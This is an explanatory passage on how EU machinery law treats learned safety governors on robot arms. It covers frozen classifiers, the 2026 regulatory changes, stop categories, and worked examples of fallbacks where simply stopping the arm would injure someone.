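Harmonised standards are those that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. If a manufacturer follows one, its product is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) confirm that a manufacturer can self-assess a listed product, such as a logic unit, only if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

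The difficult case is a frozen classifier, a neural network whose weights no longer change once the robot is in use. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". Its preamble exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen network can no longer learn, which favours the exemption, but nobody programmed its decisions in the ordinary sense, which counts against it.

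Intertek's *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* takes the broad view that a model with fixed parameters may still count as self-evolving if its training enables it to respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek sells certification, so it would gain from this interpretation. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as separate properties that together identify the products in question. On that view, a classifier with fixed parameters has the machine learning property, but someone would still have to show that its behaviour is self-evolving.

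The narrow reading fits the wording better, because "self-evolving" would add almost nothing if every trained network qualified. But the stated reasons better support the broad reading, since a frozen network is just as opaque and dependent on its data as one that keeps learning. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, a manufacturer that does not want to risk having to withdraw a product would be wise to involve a notified body.

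EU law also prohibits changes that a machine makes to its own settings or rules, including while it learns, if they could lead to a hazardous situation. A governor that raised its threshold each time a user complained about a false alarm would, after enough complaints, let dangerous movements through, so the manufacturer would have to set a limit in advance that learning can't cross. Arkin's ethical adaptor comes closer to meeting this rule because its restrictions can only tighten until people review the mission. But tightening isn't always safe for a robot arm, since an extra override can hurt someone the arm is holding up.

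For any control system, the manufacturer must also keep the log of safety-software versions available for five years after each upload. For machines with self-evolving behaviour, it must keep data on the decisions of software-based safety systems available for a year. Such a machine also must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space". The defined task is easy to specify for an arm that stacks boxes, but hard to specify for a VLA that accepts any written instruction.

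The regulation gives companies a legal reason to separate the governor from the policy. The notified body assesses only the systems that ensure safety functions. If a fixed-rule governor performs all of those functions, the VLA beneath it apparently doesn't need this assessment, however much it learned from data. The separation is less clear for a filter like KNOWS, which uses the VLA's attention to select which object to exempt, because part of the VLA then helps perform the safety function.

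### The changes of 2026

Until July 2026, a learned safety component in a robot arm was due to come under both the EU's Machinery Regulation and its AI Act. The EU then amended both laws to remove most of the overlap. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They will draw on the AI Act's rules, including those on training data, human oversight, accuracy and the reporting of serious incidents.

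The amendment didn't postpone the Machinery Regulation. A Northern Ireland Assembly note written after the amendment still gives 20 January 2027 as the starting date. So for about a year and a half, a learned governor may need assessment by a notified body while the detailed requirements for AI are still missing. During that time, manufacturers may rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act, if any are available.

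The uncertainty about frozen classifiers also affects the AI Act requirements due in 2028. Under the Act, a safety component in a product is high-risk only if the product must undergo third-party assessment, so a frozen classifier that doesn't need a notified body may also be exempt from those requirements.

IBF Solutions reports that the Commission cited the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 on 7 September 2026 under the old Machinery Directive, which expires in January 2027. The standard will need a new citation under the Machinery Regulation. In April 2026, the Commission told the Machinery Expert Group that its first decision on citations under the regulation was a priority.

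Official guidance on AI is also late. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the first four draft chapters of the Commission's guide appeared in October 2026 and cover cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. The editorial group hadn't yet fully approved the drafts on AI-based safety functions, and even the finished guide won't be legally binding.

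In the meantime, engineers can consult ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024. According to IBF Solutions' summary, the report describes risk factors and methods for using AI inside a safety function and for using AI to design one. It also covers conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, which is the arrangement SARA shield uses. A technical report contains no requirements, so following it doesn't prove compliance.

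### What a stop leaves behind

The standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three categories of stop.

| Category | How the arm stops | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power to the motors goes off at once | Brakes lock the joints, if the arm has them |
| 1 | The motors slow the arm, then the power goes off | Brakes lock the joints, if the arm has them |
| 2 | The motors slow the arm and keep their power | The motors hold the arm still |

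An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. EU law makes a similar distinction. After a normal stop, the machine must cut the energy to its actuators. It may keep the energy on where its operation requires this, but must then monitor and maintain the standstill.

The emergency stop is poorly suited to a governor's routine overrides. Under the regulation, it is a backup to other protective measures, and after someone releases the button, the machine may restart only on a separate command. An arm that used this circuit whenever a person came near would need an operator to restart it each time. In automatic mode, a machine may restart by itself after an ordinary stop if this creates no hazard, so a governor could return control to the policy after such a stop.

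Under the law, stopping a machine isn't always enough to make it safe. An emergency stop must not create additional risks, and where necessary it must trigger or allow "certain safeguard movements". The machine must also not drop any piece it is holding, even if the power fails. These provisions matter for the Simplex condition, which requires the fallback to be safe from every state the governor permits.

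### Four cases where stopping can harm

The numbers in these cases are invented, but the mechanics are ordinary.

**A clamped hand.** An arm presses someone's hand against a table with 150 newtons. In all three categories of stop, the hand stays trapped, and after category 0 or 1 the locked joints may be impossible to push away. If the hand behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, the arm only has to back off by

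$$\frac{150}{75{,}000} = 0.002 \text{ metres}$$

to remove the force. The best fallback is thus a short retreat, a few centimetres at most, back along the path by which the arm arrived. A move to a distant safe pose could drag the hand or press it harder. To choose the retreat, the governor must know where on the arm the contact is, which way the force points, and whether the way back is still clear. It also has to start the retreat before any stop cuts the power.

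A robot arm that helps someone out of a chair might support a third of their weight, about 200 newtons for a 60-kilogram person. If the arm retreats, or goes limp so the person can push it away, they fall. A category 2 stop is better at first because the arm keeps holding. But someone halfway out of a chair can't stay there for long, so the arm should then lower them slowly to the seat and call for help. The governor therefore needs to measure the load, locate the seat, and detect whether the person can stand without help. The arm also needs enough reserve power to finish the movement if mains power fails.

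Suppose a robot arm is pouring hot water from a pan at 0.1 litres per second when a child reaches towards the stream. If the arm freezes, half a litre comes out in the next five seconds. If it instead turns the pan upright through 60 degrees in one second, and the flow falls steadily to zero, only about 0.05 litres come out. The better fallback is to level the pan smoothly, hold it there, and put it down once the surface below is clear. The governor must have data on the pan's angle, roughly how full it is, and where the child is, because turning the pan too fast could throw water over the opposite rim.

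**A heavy object held by suction.** A suction cup 8 centimetres across, with the pressure inside 60 kilopascals below that of the air, pulls with about 300 newtons. That is enough to hold a 20-kilogram box from above, which weighs 196. But if the arm is lowering the box and brakes at 10 metres per second squared, the cup has to supply

$$20 \times (9.8 + 10) = 396 \text{ newtons},$$

and the box falls. Braking at no more than about 5 metres per second squared would keep hold of it. A stop that also cuts the power to the vacuum pump is worse still. If the vacuum leaks away with a time constant of five seconds, the cup drops the box after about two. The pump therefore needs its own supply or a reserve of vacuum, and the fallback should brake gently and set the box down on the nearest clear surface. The governor has to know the box's mass, the pressure in the cup, and whether anyone is underneath.

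### Choosing the fallback

The first two cases need opposite responses, but in both a person presses on the arm with 150 to 200 newtons. A governor that measures only the size of the force can't distinguish them, so its response will be wrong in one of them. Measuring the direction helps, because a person leaning on the arm pushes it down, while a hand trapped beneath it pushes it up. But a hand caught between the top of the arm and a shelf also pushes the arm down, so direction can't distinguish that case from leaning.

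A designer could train a classifier to recognise the situation and pick the fallback. That choice would then be part of a safety function, so the manufacturer would again have to determine whether a frozen classifier needs assessment by a notified body. The classifier's errors would also be harder to offset than a monitor's, because a threshold that makes one wrong choice less likely makes the opposite one more likely.

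A fixed table of fallbacks is simpler. Before the arm begins a skill such as "help to stand", the governor loads the matching fallback, here holding and then lowering, and checks that the seat is in place. For "wipe the table", it loads the short retreat. The fixed table fails when one skill can produce both emergencies, for example if the person's fingers get caught between the arm and the chair as they stand up. The designer must then add sensors that locate the contact and test a movement that frees the fingers while still carrying the weight. If no such movement exists, the governor should refuse the skill before the person puts any weight on the arm.
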